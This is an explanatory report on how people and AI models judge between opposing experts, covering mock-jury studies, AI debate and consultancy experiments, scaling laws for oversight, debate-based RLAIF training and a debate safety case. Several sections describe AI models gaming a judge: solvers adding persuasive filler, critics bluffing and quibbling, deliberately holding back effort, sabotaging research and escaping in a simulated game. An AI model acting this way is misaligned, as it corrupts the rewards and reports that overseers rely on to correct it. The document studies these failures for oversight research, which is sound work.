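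Jurors may find it easier to see why a missing control group matters than why a tester's expectations do. If a child makes mistakes after leading questions, anyone can ask how many mistakes the child would have made without them. To see why expectations matter, a juror has to imagine how a well-meaning psychologist could influence a score without noticing. The rival specialist should therefore look for an objection that the trustee can turn into a simple question of her own, like the one about the hedge's losses in earlier decades.

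Lawyers are also often poor critics of science. In a study that Kovera describes, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude an opponent's expert, and the quality of the expert's research made no difference. They rarely planned to ask about flaws in the method, and they challenged the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, so a listener could not have used their objections to tell which study was sound. The quality of the research did not affect whether judges admitted it, either. A rival with the same training as the expert should at least know where to look for flaws.

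### Groups of jurors and surface cues

Real jurors discuss a case before they decide it, but most of these experiments left out discussion. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 juries of six. The students heard recordings of a trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals at his workplace. One expert described a published study of rats with a control group and realistic doses, while the other described an unpublished study with unrealistic doses and no control group. The researchers swapped the experts' sides and the actors' voices between juries so that neither side nor voice would indicate which study was better.

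Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. This made little difference at first. Before discussing the case, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts' credibility almost equally, giving the stronger one an average of 4.5 out of 6. After discussion, they gave the stronger expert 5.1 and the weaker one 3.5, while jurors who had heard only the personal questions gave them 4.8 and 4.4.

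The jurors who knew about the flaws trusted one expert more and the other less, rather than trusting both less, and mostly did so after talking to each other. *Individual versus group decision making* suggests that earlier experiments may have found cross-examination useless partly because their jurors never talked to each other.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed within the allotted half-hour on the verdict that the better study supported. The other 19 chose the opposite verdict or failed to agree. On a 22-point scale of confidence in the better-supported verdict, jurors who had heard about the flaws averaged 17.5 at the end and the others 16.5. Both averages are well on the correct side of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with so few correct verdicts, since only about a fifth of the juries failed to agree.

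Most of the jurors' comments about the experts (80%) concerned the substance of the testimony, while 14% concerned surface matters such as credentials and fees. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on surface matters were somewhat more likely to reach the better-supported verdict, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. This is odd because the researchers had made sure that credentials and fees gave no clue to which study was better. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had already understood the flaws won over the rest by adding remarks about things like an expert's qualifications. When jurors on the wrong side made such remarks, the others found them less persuasive.

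A jury can therefore reach the right answer partly for bad reasons, as long as some of its members have good ones. A judge sitting alone has no such colleagues, so if she cannot follow the substance, she has only superficial cues to go on, and many of these can mislead her. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* lists factors that affect how jurors respond to testimony, such as an expert's gender, attractiveness, pay and manner of presentation. Knowledge may matter less than one would hope. In the experiment reported in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), changing how much an expert seemed to know had little practical effect on mock jurors' decisions.

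### What real verdicts cannot show

Court records contain thousands of cases in which laypeople chose between opposed experts, but they seldom show who was right. Boudreau and McCubbins quote the legal scholar Shari Diamond, who says there is no dependable "gold standard of truth" to compare a jury's verdict with. They therefore used mathematics problems, whose answers are known, even though a problem with two possible answers looks nothing like a trial. The mock trials use a weaker standard, since Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better study. A careless study can still reach a true conclusion, and a jury that rejected that conclusion would be wrong about the facts.

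A real verdict also depends on much more than the experts. A jury may acquit because it found the defence expert convincing, or because it disliked the main witness and ignored both experts. So even if a later discovery proved the acquittal right, it would not show that the jurors had chosen well between the experts.

The truth sometimes comes out when a court clears someone who was wrongly convicted. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes juries that trusted fingerprint evidence too much and juries that trusted it too little. Stephan Cowans went to prison because of a mistaken fingerprint match, and later said that as a juror he would have voted to convict himself. In other cases the fingerprints pointed to the defendant's innocence and the jury convicted anyway. Such cases show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how often, because they include only convictions that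 courts later overturned. They leave out the guilty people whom juries acquitted, the innocent people still in prison and all the cases that juries got right.

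## AI debaters before human and AI judges

Researchers have also tested judges by having AI models argue about questions with known answers. A language model will usually defend either answer on request, so researchers can easily put the same dispute before many judges. The judges have included ordinary people and AI models weaker than the debaters.

### One adviser as the baseline

To measure what a rival adds, an experimenter needs a comparison group of judges who hear only one expert. In the usual arrangement, called consultancy, the expert argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can usually ask questions. This is much like the trustee's afternoon with her adviser, and like a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers without hearing anyone criticise those answers.

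In most experiments the consultant defends the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes him scores 50%. Any higher score must come from the judge's own knowledge or discernment. But most real advisers are right more than half the time, which changes how much a judge gains from also hearing a rival.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They did so before and after a three-round exchange with either two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o (a debate) or one (a consultancy). They were right 70.1% of the time after 448 debates and 60.0% of the time after 448 consultancies.

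The consultancy figure averages two very different accuracy rates. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when he was wrong. Debate's ten-point advantage is over a consultant who was right only half the time. If he had been right in 70% of the sessions, the same judges would have been right about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37), matching debate. If he had been right in 90%, they would have reached 79%, but could have reached 90% by simply believing him. This assumes that the judges would have treated a reliable consultant just as they treated an unreliable one, although people who knew his record would probably have trusted him more.

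By the same figures, an unopposed consultant's success in convincing a judge is only weak evidence that he is right. Judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when he was right and 63% of the time when he was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. For verdicts after a debate, the ratio was 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3.

Elasky and colleagues instead used "open consultancy", in which the consultant works out its own answer and defends it. They thought that making a consultant defend an answer it would reject artificially weakens the baseline and so makes debate look better by comparison.

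### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments mostly used questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates with one turn a side and then with two, and neither format helped human readers answer hard questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, who had read a story that the judge had not. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman put the judges' accuracy at about 84% in the later stages, about ten points higher than with a consultant. The debates also took 68% as many words. Even after the participants had practised for several hours a week over several months, judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

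Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to Rahman and colleagues, and making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. It was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could be worse when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

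Hiding the story from the judge favours debate because the debaters can simply give her what she lacks. A debater who quotes the line in which the captain admits to sabotage gives her a fact she can understand at once and knows to be genuine, much as the water company could switch on a machine in front of the judge. Bowman pointed out that in a long enough debate the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could then ignore their arguments and read it. The trustee, by contrast, could read every document about the hedge and still be unable to check it.

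Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue for this reason that hidden information is a poor stand-in for superior ability. They tested weaker AI judges on expert-level questions, using cases where two stronger models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate the judge was right 49.2% of the time. Tossing a coin between the two answers would have done about as well. (A format in which the models could change their minds reached 62.1%.)

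### When a critic helps

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, the judge also had access to all the information. One strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then gave its opinion, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so that it could not do well by approving everything.

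In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points over open consultancy (or 7 in one pairing with a simpler prompt). In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. There the two were about equally good at this task, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's input.

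In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judges also checked the solution for themselves far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as one more opinion to report. In the successful pairings, they tested the objection, which might be, for example, an input for which the program gives the wrong output, a single case the judge could work through. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

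Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' accuracy, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening objection. This is slight evidence against the idea that a judge learns from watching experts answer each other, at least on problems where she can test an objection herself. The explanation about critics and judges is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability may account for some of the pattern.

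### Beliefs the judge already holds

People usually have an opinion about vaccines or masks before they hear a debate about them. Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges almost equally. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics.

After consultancy, the sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%, while the mainstream judges' fell from 63.4% to about 56%. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because a test of whether beliefs changed the effect of the format was not statistically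 significant (p = 0.13).

After either format, the judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25. The judges did worse than this after consultancy (0.335) and only slightly better after debate (0.231).

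### The October 2026 study: human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which most people have only a vague opinion. They ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft.

For each development, they wrote a true and a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist and that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They kept the numbers of people who held each belief roughly equal. They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it paid for research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Someone who thinks that no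 such aircraft has ever worked will probably pick the second statement, which is false.

Each participant picked a statement, read a debate about it between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy of the model, which defended one of the statements. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran.

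| Experiment | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Of the 92 people in the first experiment, 19 corrected a mistake after the debate and only 4 gave up a right answer. Among the 80 in the consultancy experiment, 16 corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a right answer. Yet confidence rose more among people who had talked to the consultant, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than among people who had read the debate, from 58 to 68.

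The 16-point rise overstates what a judge can expect. The first group began well below 50%, so even people who abandoned their first answers and guessed would have improved. Two other groups, which followed the same procedure before their discussions, gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is too large to attribute to chance, but a verdict that is right 58.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

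The size of debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, but the groups were so small that a gap this wide would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the formats were equally good. The debate group improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group, but it had started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

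After reading a debate, people who began with the false general belief improved most. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the true belief.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Participants in the second experiment might read about American policy in the 1970s and then have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. But in the researchers' test, 58.4% was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0), so the claim is not established. Their evidence is that this score is close to the 57.6% in the first experiment, but with groups of this size, the true scores could differ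 by as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

A judge might still do better by acting only when she feels sure. When the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

Majority voting also improved accuracy. The researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into groups of three, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people had more weight. The unweighted result is roughly what one should expect, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would have a correct majority about 63% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, although it had helped the mock jurors studied by Salerno and colleagues. Groups that chatted online for three to ten minutes went from 63.0%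 to 62.2%.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, though they took the true ones from specialist sources such as NASA. The questions are also simple, because answering them takes only a fact that most people don't know, whereas the trustee has to assess a long chain of reasoning.

### The October 2026 study: AI judges

The same debates did little to help AI judges. Carro and colleagues first had each model judge using its existing knowledge. They then repeated the test, instructing the model to hold the true general belief in half the cases and the false one in the other half.

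| Judge | Own view: before | After debate | Assigned view: before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only three of these ten changes are statistically significant. All three are gains, by GPT-5.2 with its own view and by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned views. Three small open models also served as judges, and none improved significantly. After debate, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge that also heard a consultant, and it did no better with debate than with consultancy.

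The left half of the table is a fairly weak test of debate. The models were already right most of the time, probably because they had seen the facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. The right half is hard to interpret because the model was told to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it met strong enough reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to believe the falsehood, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. It may have failed to follow the argument, or it may only have been playing its assigned role.

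When a jury of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority usually switched to the majority's verdict, whether they were right or not. In panels of seven that mixed five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The instructions for these panels also gave members varied personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models.

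### As the gap in ability grows

A person may be able to judge debaters slightly more capable than herself but not those who are far more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as this gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one lost. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

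They then had models of different ability play four games in which one side supervises the other. In the debate game, the supervisor was a judge who had to pick the right answer. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret killer among them. The other games asked a supervisor to find a fault that a model had hidden in a computer program, and to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. From the results they estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points stronger:

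| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. An estimate of 51.7% therefore means the judge learns almost nothing from the debate at this gap. The estimates already allow the supervisor some help. Instead of checking the strongest system directly, a trusted model may check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on, but every check has to succeed.

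These percentages come from lines fitted to the results and extended beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so nobody observed a gap of 400. Each debate set contained just 20 questions.

The results within the range tested were more encouraging. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models made better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge. We would expect this if skill helps honest debaters as much as dishonest ones. On the fourth set, the abilities of the judge and the debaters made little difference.

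### Why the results differ

The results of the experiments with human judges correspond fairly well to how much the debaters could prove. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio of a verdict, assuming that judges are equally accurate whichever side is right.

| Experiment | What the debaters could offer | Right after debate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | Up to 88% | Up to 7.3 |
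| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | About 84% | About 5.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing reference sources | 70.1% | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups pooled | Statements that readers could not check | 58.6% | 1.4 |

The economists' models of verifiable evidence would predict this order. In one of the October debates, the honest side says that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other side replies that research showed reliable supersonic flight to be unworkable. A reader who has never heard of Concorde and cannot look it up has only two assertions to compare. But the experiments differ in other ways. Michael's participants trained for months, while each person in the October study judged a single debate. The ratios also reflect what people knew beforehand, since Rahman's judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debate began.

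Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large, though they did not vary the gap directly. A judge who knows as much as the debaters learns nothing from them, and one who knows far too little cannot evaluate what they say. The collapse of Gemma 3 4B fits this idea, as do Kenton's results. But the humans in the October study improved, even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges were. People may be better at changing their minds for good reasons.

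The two studies of prior beliefs found opposite effects on AI judges' accuracy. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when Rahman and colleagues gave it a real participant's background and COVID-19 opinions, and 69.8% of the time without them. In the October study, assigned beliefs limited accuracy to between 51% and 61%. Rahman's personas included general opinions about masks and vaccines, while half the judges in the October study were assigned a belief that directly implied the wrong answer, which is much harder to argue a model out of.

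Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots trained on human ratings often refuse to argue for a wrong answer, and that models argue better for what they already believe. If the dishonest debater argues weakly, the honest side's task is too easy, so judges may do worse against a system that tries hard to deceive them. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required each debater to defend a consistent position, because they feared that the two would otherwise drift towards agreement. This requirement may be another reason their judges did worse than earlier ones.

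All the models in these experiments were out of date by October 2026. Rahman's debaters were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Engels and colleagues ran most of their tests between February and April 2025. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the debater in the October study, had a successor by the time Elasky and colleagues published their results in May. Elasky and colleagues' most capable pairings were the ones that gained from debate, so tests on older models may understate how much AI judges can now learn from a critic. Human judges have not improved in the meantime, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of how well they judge the newest debaters.

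## Debate in the training and approval of AI systems

The debaters in most of these experiments were not trained on the judges' verdicts. But Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI models, and researchers have since used verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. In this method, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

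If the task has an answer key, a program can do the scoring. But there is no key for a research plan, or for whether a piece of software will be easy to maintain, and people cannot read millions of attempts. A developer can use another AI model as the judge instead, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Debate adds a critic to this:

1. The model in training (the solver) answers a question.
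2. A critic, often the same model in a second role, argues against the answer.
3. A weaker model reads both and decides whether the answer is right.
4. The solver earns a reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns one if the judge rejects it.
5. The developer adjusts the model so that whatever earned a reward in either role becomes more likely.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from their team at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep only the solver's first answer once the model is in use. The critic and the judge are there to make the training rewards accurate, so users never see a debate. The trustee's adviser would be in a similar position if he had spent years defending his recommendations against a rival, before a board that paid him only when it took his side, and now advised her without the rival present.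 She would have reason to trust him if he could have won over the board only by being right.

### Learning whatever wins

Suppose a solver gets 70% of its problems right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The judge is then 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and the solver earns a reward 69% of the time. Now suppose that one answer in a thousand happens to include a confident remark that makes the judge accept 97% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. In a one-off test, this would hardly affect the results. But in training, answers with the remark earn a reward 92% of the time, so the solver will include it more and more often. Even a solver that got every problem right without the remark would earn a reward only 90% of the time. Once every answer includes the remark, the judge is only 1.2 times as likely to accept a right answer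 as a wrong one, so acceptance is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

Researchers call this reward hacking. A judge's success rate before the debaters are trained may poorly predict its success rate afterwards, because the debaters learn what persuades that judge. Debate should help, since the critic is rewarded for exposing such a remark, but it is rewarded just as much for persuading the judge to reject a right answer.

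In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear benefit from training debaters. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to match human verdicts. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

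The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a different judge, the debaters that had done best with the old judge also did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained with.

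The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered little. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants' cases for opposite answers, and 77% after a debate. Neither consultant had seen the other's case, so most of the benefit came from having a case for each answer. Debates with one turn per side also did as well as longer ones.

### How accurate the rewards would be

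In a May 2026 study of programming problems and visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately a judge could have assigned rewards, though they did not train any models. Besides debate and consultancy, they tested a judge that saw only the problem and the answer, which is close to ordinary RLAIF. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge: Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. In those three, adding the critic's opening statement to the bare answer raised the judge's score by 14 to 18.5 points. Debate did not help in the other two pairings, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B.

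The table gives the judge's scores on the programming problems, out of 100.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| The same, with simpler instructions for the judge | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-122B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
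| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 79.2 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 78.7 |

A stronger judge or simpler instructions raised the Qwen scores without a critic but hardly changed the scores with one. In the successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within about 3 points of the critic's own verdicts. The judge seems to have gained mainly by checking the critic's verdict and then adopting it. This works well if the critic gives its honest assessment, and the critics in this study were free to agree with the solver. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer is less reliable.

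Elasky and colleagues think that accepting a wrong answer in training is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while the second only withholds a reward. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected right ones about equally often after either.

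It is still unclear when a developer should expect this benefit. The May study attributed the benefit to the critic's advantage over the judge. In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal instead say that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. They rewrote the post in June to include a mathematics test.

Faulty answer keys can also make debate look worse than it is. In earlier work by the same group on another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to errors in the tasks and their tests. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, which makes ten dates from 1 to 10 January. Both debaters gave ten and the judge accepted this, but the test marked it wrong because it required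 nine. An automated review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

### Training the solver and the critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the August paper behind the DeepMind post, went on to train a model on the verdicts. The model was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and played both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged throughout. The problems resembled those in a mathematics competition for American school students, so the researchers had an answer key, but they used it only to measure results. They compared three formats:

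- **Answer alone:** the judge reads only the solver's answer.
- **Answer and critique:** the judge also reads the critic's objection.
- **Answer, critique and rebuttal:** the solver gets to reply before the judge decides.

The judge voted eight times on each answer. If it accepted the answer six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A further run based the solver's rewards on the answer key, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect scoring.

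Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. In the invented example of the confident remark, the coefficient would fall from 0.69 to 0.29 as the remark spread to every answer. The real judge's reliability fell similarly when it saw only answers. Meanwhile, the solver's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems rose at first and then declined. By 60% through training, almost every answer contained material that helped sway the judge but did not help solve the problem.

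With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the answer alone and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two figures, but that is only two percentage points. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

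The comparison used only eight runs, three with the answer alone, four with a critique and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also made the model learn four times more slowly in the debate runs to keep training stable, and only half of each batch of examples trained the solver. Slower learning might therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

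The researchers also trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, which made reward hacking appear sooner. They suspect that a way of fooling the judge works on nearly any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's answers to many others.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

The critic was told to confirm right answers but earned nothing for doing so. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language. In early trials without a word limit, its long objections won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they might also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues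 think debate training will end in the critic hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players in some such way.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if the critic lies, since they discard its arguments and keep only the solver's answers. This makes some sense, because training can work even when most verdicts are wrong. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn a reward four times as often as wrong ones (20% against 5%), so the solver still gains by being right. Kenton and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment in which the solver similarly became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. But anyone who relied on the verdicts, as the trustee does, would reject most of the right answers.

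A rebuttal lets the solver answer a dishonest critic. In preliminary trials with the ordinary judge, rebuttals gave no advantage. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. With this judge, the critic often bluffed about what the solver had written. The judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy were both highest when the judge read a critique and a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with the answer alone. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and critiques alone. The weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start but got worse at about the same rate.

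This result is some of the better evidence that a judge can benefit from hearing experts answer each other. Arnesen and Elasky had found that this made little difference, but the critics in Elasky's study had not learned to bluff, so rebuttals had less to correct. However, training also made the solver's rebuttals louder and more accusatory, and Kenton and colleagues call the result only tentatively encouraging.

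A more knowledgeable critic might not help much with such judges. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for stating correctly whether an answer was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give the critic useful feedback, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

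### A safety case built on debate

A developer might also use debate training as a reason to approve a system for use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by inventing results. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and hands over a research paper. The company then resets everything.

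Their argument has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | Proofs that good debaters can exist; signs in experiments that learning levels off | A way to show that the system is not holding back |
| A system that debates this well is nearly always correct | Proofs that rest on strong assumptions; mixed experiments | Tests of those assumptions and of human judges' consistent errors |
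| It will stay nearly as correct in use | An argument for continuing to train it in use | A demonstration that this works |
| Its remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | A plan for isolating and resetting the system | An analysis of a real system in a real setting |

Even if each premise were 80% likely given those before it, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance of being sound.

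The first premise is hard to establish because training can reward only the arguments that debaters make. If a critic could raise a winning objection but never does, its performance will level off just as if it had no such objection. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. In the August study, neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training. This suggests that they had settled into stable strategies, but better ones may have existed.

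That study also included a small test of a system that starts out misbehaving. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs also told the critic to mislead the judge. During training the solver stopped following the instruction, because right answers earned more reward, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave the harder case, a model that has learned to deceive, for later work.

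For the second premise, Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities for the solver's subclaims. The proofs require arguments that survive small errors in their steps, and nobody knows how many research questions have such arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built a version of this game with trained language models and questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

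The second premise also depends on the people whose judgements the AI judge imitates. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if most people share a mistake, the system would learn to give the same wrong answer every time. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but admit that the results may not carry over to other fields.

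The third premise is that a system that is honest in training, meaning that it gives correct answers, will stay honest in use. This could fail if the system behaves well only while it is rewarded for it, or if it meets questions unlike any it trained on. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the system while it is in use. Debates would continue over its answers and actions, and the developer would keep adjusting it according to the verdicts, so it would face the same pressure to be correct as it did in training.

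None of the studies described here tested this step. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems the solver had not trained on, which is evidence that its skill carries over to new problems of the same kind. But that is much weaker than evidence that a system will stay honest when it has the power to do harm and no critic is watching. The continual debates in the safety case are also quite different from the DeepMind team's plan to keep only the first answer.

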